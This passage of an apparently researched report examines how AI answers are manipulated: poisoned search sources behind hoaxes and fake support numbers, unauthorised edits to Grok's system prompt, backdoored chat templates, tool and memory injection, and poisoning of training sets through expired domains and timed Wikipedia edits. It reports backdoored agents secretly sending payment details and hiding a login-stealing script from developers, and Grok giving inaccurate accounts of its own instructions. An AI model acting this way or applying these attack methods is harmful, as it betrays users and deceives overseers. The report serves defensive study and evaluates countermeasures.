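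The effect also depended on the subject. When STORM received the planted text, it always named an invented roadside-assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page, probably because health authorities' websites dominated the results.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying this in their communities. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes a similar case in which marketing firms flooded the r/biohackers community with promotional posts aimed at ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The Cornell Tech team responded by running another simulation with 460 questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of the questions and recommended a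 non-existent compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%).

None of these percentages applies directly to ChatGPT or Gemini. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers did not attack commercial products because they would have had to publish false text where real users could find it. They did count the citations that two of those products gave for the 176 questions. User-written pages accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12%) but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. The paper also cites Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily modify 7% to 30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used when searching. Exposure to this attack therefore probably varies widely between products.

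### The rabies hoax

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above search results, falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* lists the two sources the answer cited, a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Press accounts traced the story to a Reddit community, r/poisonai, whose members publish absurd headlines hoping that AI companies will collect them. The community began in January and had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

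In the screenshot that spread online, the user asked when Trump had died of rabies, which assumed that he had. News organisations had no reason to report that the president did not have rabies, so a search for the words in the question would mainly find the hoax. The ABC link then made it look as if an established outlet had confirmed the story. Nobody seems to have measured whether a neutral question, such as whether Trump was alive, produced the same answer, or how many people saw the false answer. The public record covers one product and one false story.

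The details of the incident fit poisoned retrieval much better than corrupted training. The answer gave 7 June as the date of death, cited web pages as its sources and appeared within weeks of that date, far too soon for a developer to have collected the story, trained a model on it and released the result. The hoaxers set out to poison training data, but their documented success came through search. Several accounts still treat the incident as corruption of a model's training. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes it partly to poisoned training data, and Gray (2026) uses a similar image in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*.

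### Fake customer-service numbers

Criminals have used the same weakness for fraud. In September 2026 the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a campaign called Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the attackers post fake support numbers in bulk on social networks and on government and university websites. Someone who asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews how to cancel a flight may receive one of these numbers. The call centre that answers sounds professional, offers to do what the caller wants and charges far more than the airline would.

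The researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, with thousands of new posts a day. Deleting a post doesn't always help, because archived copies remain available to search engines. The figure of 374 counts the brands targeted, and Globes doesn't report what share of answers contained a fake number, either across the brands or for any one of them.

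Google told the researchers that misleading AI output was outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible because a model's answers vary between queries. Answers do vary, which is a reason to ask each question many times and record how often the false number appears, since a single answer without it would not show that the problem had gone.

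Other reports describe the same fraud. ISPreview (2026) covered a warning from the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 that AI search results were giving its customers fake support numbers. Gizmodo reported that the AI security company Aurascape had earlier found planted numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and that con artists had used the trick on ordinary Google searches for years. Aurascape sells protection against such attacks, but *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026), written by a consumer ombudsman, describes travellers who lost thousands of dollars. Separate reports from telecoms, travel and banking leave little doubt that the fraud exists, but its frequency is unknown.

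### Phishing pages and fake shops

Two companies have counted dangerous links in large numbers of AI answers. Both sell brand protection, which means finding and removing sites that impersonate a client, so both benefit commercially if the problem looks serious. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) tested questions about how to log in to the websites of large banks and retailers. Podqi asked where to buy products from 151 brands, and the fullest account of its results is Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026).

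| | Netcraft | Podqi |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | June 2026 | September 2026, two rounds |
| Products | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Answers | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted | Live malicious links | Fake shops, sellers of suspected counterfeits, abandoned domains |
| Share of answers affected | 1.7% | About 9% |

Netcraft's definition is the stricter one. Its 1.7% is roughly 50 answers, and malicious links made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links. In one case, Copilot's first link was a phishing page imitating the US bank Wells Fargo's login page. The average user would rarely see such a link, but even a rare one could do considerable damage when a bank has millions of customers.

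Podqi found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. It counted every mention, including warnings, and it counted abandoned domains because a fraudster might buy them later. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57% of the affected answers recommended the site, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

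Perplexity did worst in both tests, which makes the ranking somewhat more credible than either firm's result alone. Perplexity responded to Podqi's findings by citing its high scores in independent tests, but accepted that no system is perfectly accurate. OpenAI and Google said they were still improving their protection against fraudulent sites.

Neither test shows how many of these sites were designed to attract AI systems. An ordinary phishing page can appear in an AI answer simply because a search engine indexed it, though Netcraft regards its results as a sign that criminals are exploiting generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI products will retrieve and cite them. TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to copies of the Russell & Bromley and Dunelm websites, where shoppers paid for goods that never came. The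 fraud was deliberate, but the copies might have been built for search engines, advertisements or email.

A Fudan University study cited by Netcraft provides better evidence that design matters. The AI search engines it tested filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, but techniques aimed at AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Doubling a very low rate can still leave it low.

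### Wrong answers that nobody planted

AI products also pick bad sources, or invent them, without any attacker. The consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions on subjects such as money, health and travel, under controlled conditions and with no manipulation, and found inaccurate and risky advice. Any measure of poisoning's effects has to subtract these errors.

In 2025, Netcraft found that 34% of the web addresses models gave for a company's website did not belong to that company. The models had made up most of them, and many were unregistered or inactive. A criminal could register one and wait for visitors, but the original mistake was the model's. Techlicious objected that Netcraft had tested the GPT-4.1 family of models without saying whether they could search the web, as the public ChatGPT could. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing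 Scams* does report one live case, in which Perplexity recommended a phishing page. The fall from 34% in 2025 to 1.7% in 2026 does not show an improvement of that size, because the first figure covers any address outside the brand's control and the second covers only live malicious links.

Podqi's test mixes the two problems. Risky addresses appeared in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites, and sometimes the chatbot had invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Results were about twice as bad for smaller brands as for well-known ones, perhaps because there are fewer reliable web pages about them.

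Repeated claims can mislead a model even when nobody intends to deceive it. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* describes how the marketing agency traced a claim about its high staff turnover to one client's 2018 review, which business directories had copied. AI answers to questions about the agency repeated the claim 67 times. Seer takes this as evidence that models count copies as corroboration. It published its actual staff retention rate, 79.2%, and Perplexity cited the new page the same day. By February, Perplexity had changed its choice of sources and no longer cited the page. The agency was writing about its own reputation, but its account shows how quickly AI search can pick up a source or drop it.

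An investigator needs more than a wrong answer to show manipulation. Germain and the members of r/poisonai openly said what they had done. For Dark Sourcery, the evidence is the volume and pattern of the posts. Neither Netcraft nor Podqi has published comparable evidence for most of the sites it counted.

### Retrieved today or learned in training?

Removing a false page, or getting other pages ranked above it, will eventually correct an answer that came from a search, but not one that the model learned in training. In the Grok incidents, someone edited the chatbot's own prompt rather than its search sources or training data.

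News coverage often blurs the distinction between poisoned training data and poisoned retrieval sources. Schneier (2026) discusses Germain's hot-dog article under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, although the products repeated Germain's claim within about a day, which suggests retrieval rather than training. Retrieval can also correct a false answer when better sources appear. In a comment below the post from 25 February, a reader who had asked Grok the same question reported that it described Germain's article as a deliberate fake. By then, search engines could find coverage of the hoax.

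Asking the same model with web search switched off would show whether a false claim depended on retrieval. If the model still gave the claim, it would have to be in the model's weights or be a guess. Comparing the answer with that of a model trained before the claim existed could help rule out a guess. No one has published such a test for the hot-dog title, the rabies story or the fake support numbers. All three appear to come from retrieval, because the products either cited live pages or changed their answers soon after the text appeared. Netcraft warns of a future risk that malicious pages could also enter common training sets.

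### The Pravda network

The dispute over Russian propaganda in chatbot answers depends on the same distinctions. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people read the sites, the organisation suggested in early 2025 that they were really aimed at AI developers' data collectors. It called this practice "LLM grooming".

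NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sources, including to AI firms, published an audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and the rest gave no substantive reply. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to an article from the network.

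Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They audited four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often describing the claim as unverified or disputed. Most of these references were on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that such gaps, known as data voids, explained the citations better than successful grooming.

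The two studies' results are closer than they look. NewsGuard's 33% counts repetitions of a claim from any source, and much of the network's material also appears on the Russian sites it copies, so a repeated claim doesn't prove that the chatbot got it from Pravda. A link to Pravda does prove this, and the studies' figures for links were 12% and 8%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the questions, because NewsGuard chose only claims that the network was known to push, and a third of its prompts imitated a propagandist.

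A data void also does not rule out manipulation. Germain's page and the rabies story both succeeded where there was little accurate text to compete with them, and an attacker can look for such gaps or create one by inventing an event. Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that the network does not dominate chatbot answers on well-covered subjects, but their audit cannot establish why the network's owners publish so much. Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed a model's weights, which grooming in the original sense would require.

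### How often does poisoning succeed across all queries?

No public test answers this question, mainly because every tester chose questions where trouble seemed likely. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov picked subjects where people value strangers' advice and manipulation could be profitable. NewsGuard started from known falsehoods. Podqi prepared its prompts in advance instead of drawing them from real shoppers' conversations.

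The choice of questions can change a test's result even when the products stay the same. Podqi found that questions about regional shops led to a risky site 16% of the time. Suppose the rate for all other shopping questions is 7%. The overall rate would then be 11.5% in a test where half the questions were regional, and 7.9% in one where a tenth were. The rate would be lower still across everything people ask a chatbot, including requests to fix code or rewrite an email, but nobody outside the companies knows the mix of questions.

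Failed attempts are also missing. A planted page that no chatbot cites produces no news story, so the known incidents reveal little about an attacker's chance of success. Germain's test shows that one page can be enough, but not how many of the pages published for this purpose work. The simulated attacks do count failures, but they leave out moderation, and a Reddit comment that a moderator deletes within an hour may never reach a search index.

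Results also go out of date quickly. Between Podqi's two rounds in September, the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7%. This could be because the products, the search results or the sites themselves changed. Podqi also did not measure how many people would click on a dangerous link or pay, so these figures do not show actual losses.

A proper estimate would require taking a random sample of real queries, recording the sources behind each answer, and rerunning every affected query without the suspect source. The rerun would separate answers that the planted text changed from those that would have been wrong anyway. Only the companies that operate these products have the logs to do this.

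## What happens when someone edits the prompts a model runs on?

An edit to the system prompt can affect every answer a model gives, while a planted web page changes an answer only when a search returns it. The best-documented cases of edited prompts concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

### Two unapproved edits to Grok

In February 2025, Grok users noticed a new line in its system prompt, which xAI did not hide, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line, believing it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it, as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. xAI removed the line once users complained, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that keeping the prompts open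 worked. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, the edit probably went through the normal review and nobody objected.

The next edit was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC tested the chatbot and got the same kind of reply.

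In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented xAI's code review. The company didn't name the person, publish the text of the edit or explain how it got past the review, so outsiders can't tell which control would have stopped it.

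Grok gave conflicting answers about its instructions. Its reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports other replies stating that it had received instructions to treat the claim as real. A model generates descriptions of its own prompt as it does any other answer, so they can be wrong.

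A supposed copy of the temporary prompt also circulated on X, but Grok had produced it, so it may not be accurate. It included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. The Decoder suggests that this might explain why Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll on 15 May. xAI did not say whether the two were connected. If they were, an instruction meant for one subject affected Grok's answers on another, and an operator who tested only the first subject would miss the problem.

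### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated record of every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a software update, not a rogue employee. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to code that feeds the bot restored instructions that xAI had retired. The company then experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible, and blamed instructions to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering, and to reply as a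 human would. These instructions led Grok to give too much weight to earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, which made it easier for strangers to steer.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. If xAI's times are all Pacific, the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept replying for at least three hours after xAI noticed. A round-the-clock team may have been on duty, but it did not stop the replies quickly.

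The promise to publish prompts also fell short. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed does not appear in the history of its published prompts. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. In February, users had caught the bad edit by looking at the prompt Grok was using. A separately maintained copy is weaker evidence because nobody outside the company can check that it matches the live prompt.

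Musk offered another explanation for the July replies in a post that appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly true. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful post will do the most harm in a model that has learned to write hateful posts fluently. Separating the two causes would require comparing several models with and without the blamed prompt lines. xAI described its own experiments but did not release the results.

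A later prompt fix went better. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about a Nazi-themed name that Grok had used for itself during the July episode. Output from a faulty prompt had become a bad retrieval source. xAI changed the prompt again, and Willison (2025) linked to the exact edit on GitHub.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) reported that xAI was still regularly publishing prompts for several Grok products. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps with a log of changes, but these prompts did not apply to the version that developers build on and left out descriptions of the model's tools. The institute found no similar disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The EU's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include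 the system prompt in a report on each model, which helps officials more than the public.

Published prompts don't always come with their edit history. xAI released the code of its programming agent Grok Build, including the agent's prompts, in July 2026, but Willison (2026) notes that everything arrived as one change. Readers therefore can't tell from the release how the prompts had been edited before that day.

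Even a complete log of prompt edits would miss other changes that affect a chatbot's answers. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspects that xAI trained the model further or adjusted its outputs. A change in the posts and pages that Grok retrieved might have had the same effect.

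### Chat templates

Grok's prompt is stored on xAI's servers, so changing it requires inside access or a break-in. But an outsider who repackages an open model can alter its chat template before the victim installs it.

Suppose the company with the £150 hotel limit runs its assistant on an open model that somebody else has repackaged. The operator's prompt says to answer only from company policy. The template uses markers to label that prompt as system text and the employee's question as user text. The model has no other evidence of who wrote what. If an altered template adds a sentence between the system markers, the model receives it exactly as if the operator had written it. Developers train models to give system text priority over user text, so the added sentence gets that priority too.

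Fogel and colleagues, at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, studied templates that add such an instruction only when a trigger is present. Their paper, for the CCS security conference in November 2026, defines the altered template T′ in terms of the original T and a conversation m:

T′(m) = T(m) with the attacker's instruction placed in front, if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

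Testing rarely finds the backdoor because, as the second line shows, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the original template until somebody writes the trigger. An attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims already use often, and then needs no further contact with them. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a program that may be hundreds of lines long.

The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger in the question. Accuracy averaged 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger.

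| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The planted instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers, so the fall in accuracy measures how closely a model follows its system prompt. Larger Llama models followed the instruction more closely. Fogel and colleagues found that models with a stronger record of following instructions were generally easier to exploit, though they did not establish causation. Using a better model therefore does not protect against this attack and may increase the risk.

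When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, accuracy changed by 1.7 points on average and by at most 6 points, for GPT-OSS-20B. The backdoor is very unlikely to have caused these changes, because an untriggered template gives the model the same text as the original. Three of the models also ran on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model file. Their triggered accuracy stayed between 2% and 10% on all four, because each engine carries out the template's instructions before the model runs. The other 15 models ran on only one engine.

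In a second test, the planted instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was present, the models included the address in 91% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the page that readers don't see, and 68% when it was encoded. None of them included it without the trigger.

*BadTemplate*, from February 2026, found a similar weakness in nine models, three of them closed. Its attack makes a model misclassify text when a chosen word or sentence appears, for instance by calling a negative review positive. The highest success rate it reports is 100%. The closed models are less exposed in practice because their customers do not download templates from third parties.

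### From wrong answers to wrong actions

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages. Fogel and colleagues put altered templates into two widely used open-source agents without changing the agents' own software. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's test payment details to a server that the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase as usual. In five triggered trials, a coding agent added a hidden script to the web application it was building and didn't mention it to the developer. The script collected login data from people who opened the finished application. The researchers saw nothing wrong in the untriggered trials.

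These are small demonstrations. The researchers also ran two standard sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, with three models and 3,868 attempts in total. The attacker wants the agent to carry out a harmful task alongside the user's in AgentDojo, and to use a planted tool in Agent Security Bench.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | AgentDojo, untriggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered | Agent Security Bench, untriggered |
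|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | under 1% | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | under 1% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | under 1% | 16% | 7% |

The paper describes the attack as reliable, which fits Mistral-8B better than the other two models. Qwen3-8B resisted most attempts, but it rarely refused, and the researchers' reading of its reasoning suggests that its resistance was mostly luck. In about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks, the model thought about the user's task and did not address the planted instruction. In 28% it ran out of room for reasoning before it acted, and in 15% it copied an account number wrongly.

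The two benchmarks included four defences against hidden instructions, which did little to stop the attack. In Agent Security Bench, the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B was still 79% when delimiters marked off untrusted text, and 82% when the user's task was repeated after each piece of outside text. Adding a warning to ignore other instructions reduced it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. Such defences treat the user's messages or retrieved documents as suspect, while the template places the attacker's instruction in the trusted text. A filter that read the fully assembled prompt could in principle detect the instruction, but only when a request contained the trigger.

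Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe program code, so they don't flag an English sentence inside a template. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home, said users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. The study shows that poisoned templates can pass these scans, but the researchers made all the ones it used, so it doesn't estimate how many are in circulation.

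Defenders can also use the same position in the prompt. The researchers wrote templates that strip fake role markers from a user's message and label the message as untrusted. Together with a safety-minded system prompt, these templates raised the average refusal rate across seven models from 61% to 73% on 100 known jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get round a model's safety training). The models refused almost no harmless questions. This protects against hostile users but not against whoever writes the template, so Fogel and colleagues want to control who writes templates rather than limit what templates can do.

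### Instructions that agents keep on file

Agents load more standing text than chatbots do. If the travel assistant could book hotels, its working folder might contain a file with instructions to use the company's booking site. Each tool would have a description that the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. The assistant might have a skill (a folder of instructions for one kind of job, such as filing an expense claim). It might also keep memories from earlier sessions, such as a note that an employee prefers hotels near the station.

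Instruction files, tool descriptions and saved memories all reach the model as text, but different people can change each one. Anyone who can edit the project can change its instruction file. A tool's supplier may be able to rewrite the tool's description long after the company approved it. Saved memories are the most exposed, because the agent writes them and may do so just after reading a stranger's web page.

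In the Agent Security Bench tests, every task included a planted tool among the legitimate ones. With the original template and no trigger, GPT-OSS-20B used the planted tool in 17% of attempts, although nothing had instructed it to prefer that tool. Qwen3-8B did so in 6% and Mistral-8B in 2%. Fogel and colleagues think GPT-OSS-20B too readily picked tools whose descriptions sounded suitable. If they are right, an attacker who can write only a tool description may not need a backdoor.

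In August 2026, users of X wrote false and abusive claims about Musk in their profile biographies, and Grok repeated them in its replies, as IBTimes UK (2026) and InternetUA (2026) report. A profile biography works much like a saved memory because its owner writes it once and it can affect every later exchange in which the bot reads it. Grok attributed the replies to prompt injection, which is again only the model's own account, though it fits what the users did. Neither report gives the number of affected replies. xAI's published prompts and code reviews could not have caught these edits because the text belonged to the users.

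### Checks suited to short, stable text

Prompts and templates are easier to protect than a web-scale corpus because they are short enough for a person to read, they rarely change, and somebody normally has the authority to approve them. But there is little evidence that the available controls work.

| Control | What it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a template's hash with the publisher's | Any change since the publisher's version | Fogel and colleagues released a tool but no detection rate |
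| Scanning templates for suspicious logic | Known patterns of backdoor | Proposed, with a claim that it would have caught two poisoned files |
| Asking a language model to judge a template | Instructions that look harmful | *BadTemplate* tested it, and it caught only a small fraction |
| Signing prompts and templates | Changes by anyone without an approved key | Proposed |
| Review by a second person | Harmful text that the reviewer recognises | No controlled test; failed in both of Grok's unapproved edits |
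| Public change log | Edits that the operator publishes | No controlled test; missed a line in Grok's July episode |
| Pinning tool descriptions | Changes made after approval | Proposed |

The comparison tool extracts the templates from two model files and computes a SHA-256 hash of each. If the hashes differ, it prints the added and removed lines, and an automated process can halt the release. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expects a pattern scanner can rewrite the backdoor's logic in a form the scanner doesn't recognise. Disguising the backdoor this way doesn't defeat the comparison tool.

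The researchers worry that checking hashes would raise false alarms, because companies often change a template for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions or safety rules, and every change produces a mismatch. They conclude that simple comparison is impractical at scale. There is some room for doubt, because their figures show that an average of about 575 GGUF files on Hugging Face share each distinct template. A platform could review each template once, record its hash and automatically recognise every later copy. Reviewers would still have to keep up with new templates, and nobody has measured how much work that would take.

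A single company has an easier job because it can read the differences once, approve the template and reject any file whose hash doesn't match. With llama.cpp, one of the engines in the study, it can also avoid the bundled template by loading one it has reviewed from a separate file. Neither measure helps if the original publisher's template was already malicious.

GGUF files currently circulate without signatures or any record of who built them. Even if publishers signed them, the company would have to decide in advance whose signatures its software accepts, because an attacker can sign a malicious file too.

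Signing can also make review harder to avoid. If the server loads a system prompt only when two people have signed it, no employee can deploy an edit alone. Under that rule, the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would have required an accomplice or a way around the server's check. xAI promised in a public statement that employees would no longer be able to change prompts without review, but did not say there whether software or only company policy enforces this.

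In the July episode, the retired instructions came back through a change in the surrounding code, so checking the prompt file isn't enough. The check has to cover the text that reaches the model. That text differs for every user, but an operator can assemble the prompt for a few standard conversations and compare the results with approved copies. This would probably have revealed the retired instructions. It would miss a template backdoor unless one of the standard conversations happened to contain the trigger, so the operator has to hash the template program as well.

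Pinning applies the same idea to tools. The company records a hash of each tool's description when it approves the tool, and the agent stops using the tool if the description changes. This would stop a supplier from secretly adding instructions later. It would not catch a description that was misleading from the start, like those in Agent Security Bench, or a tool whose behaviour changed while its description stayed the same. The studies of templates did not test pinning. It suits instruction files and skills, which rarely change, but not memories, which an agent must be able to update. For memories, the operator could instead record where each note came from and keep notes based on outside pages separate from those the user confirmed.

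### Harmful edits that the operator approves

On 7 July 2025, the same day as the faulty software update, xAI deliberately changed Grok's prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Users complained that its answers had moved to the right. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt. The evidence is a few replies, with no comparison of answers to the same questions before and after the change. xAI later blamed different lines for the antisemitic posts.

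If the critics were right that the edit made Grok's answers worse, hashes, signatures and pinning still would not have blocked it, just as they would not block a hotel limit that was already wrong when it was approved. A public log would have let outsiders see the edit and object, but only once it was live.

Only a person who reads the new text and considers its effects can object beforehand. That person needs the authority to refuse, which may be hard for an employee when the request comes from the head of the company. The February edit also shows that a reviewer can read a harmful line and still approve it. Running a fixed set of ordinary questions before and after each edit would give reviewers more concrete evidence. It would very likely have exposed the May edit, which affected answers to questions about baseball and television. It would not have settled the argument over the July instructions,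 because people can agree on exactly how the answers changed and still disagree about whether the change was harmful.

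## Can an outsider get text into a web-scale training set?

Changing Grok's prompt took inside access or a way round xAI's checks. Adding text to training data requires neither, because the data consists mostly of web pages and anyone can write on the web. But developers discard most of what they collect. The Olmo 3 team kept about one web document in eighty, so a page put up by a stranger is unlikely to be included, and the stranger usually can't tell whether it was.

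Researchers have measured three ways to improve those odds. An attacker can take over a web address that a dataset already lists, edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy, or post comments on so many pages that some survive. The measurements suggest all three are feasible, but nobody has caught an attacker using any of them on a training set. The poisoned text researchers have found in web archives came from websites run by its creators.

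### Taking over an address that a dataset lists

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the files, usually because distributing them would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Suppose one entry pairs the address of a photograph with the caption "red bus in Leeds". If the site's owner stops paying for the domain, anyone can register it and put a different picture at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

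Carlini and colleagues looked for such lapsed domains in ten image datasets. They checked every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. Every dataset had some. Five of the ten show the range:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
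| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and the domains of some of the first sites they visited had expired by the end.

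The attack affects only people who download the content after the domain changes hands, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the listed images. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary visitors and crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Over six months, more than 800 downloads passed this strict test. The researchers could have poisoned all of them, but they answered every request with a "not found" error.

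The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already tried it. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different images. One domain in CC-3M met both criteria, but it belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements. They found no attack in LAION-400M either, but 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains served at least one changed image by August 2022, and they could inspect only a few thousand of them. They could easily have missed a small attack among so many innocent changes.

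The measurements concern images, and the attacker can't alter their captions. Even so, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images in a simulation made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Language models, however, learn mainly from text. The usual source of that text, Common Crawl, publishes archived copies of pages, so buying a domain doesn't change the copies already in the archive. Six of the ten datasets have also added content hashes, which expose a swapped image if the user checks them.

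### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from collecting its live pages and instead offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so they would probably remove a randomly timed edit before the next dump. Frontrunning means making the edit just before the page is copied.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, dumps of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, and each went through its share of the articles in numerical order. The whole job took nearly a day, but its pace hardly changed from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time. That made the moment of copying easy to estimate:

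predicted time = start of new dump + (time the last dump reached the article − start of last dump)

If the last dump began at midnight and reached an article at 09:20, a new dump that begins at 02:00 should reach it at about 11:20. The researchers worked out the earlier times from Wikipedia's public edit history, and most of their predictions were accurate to within about half an hour.

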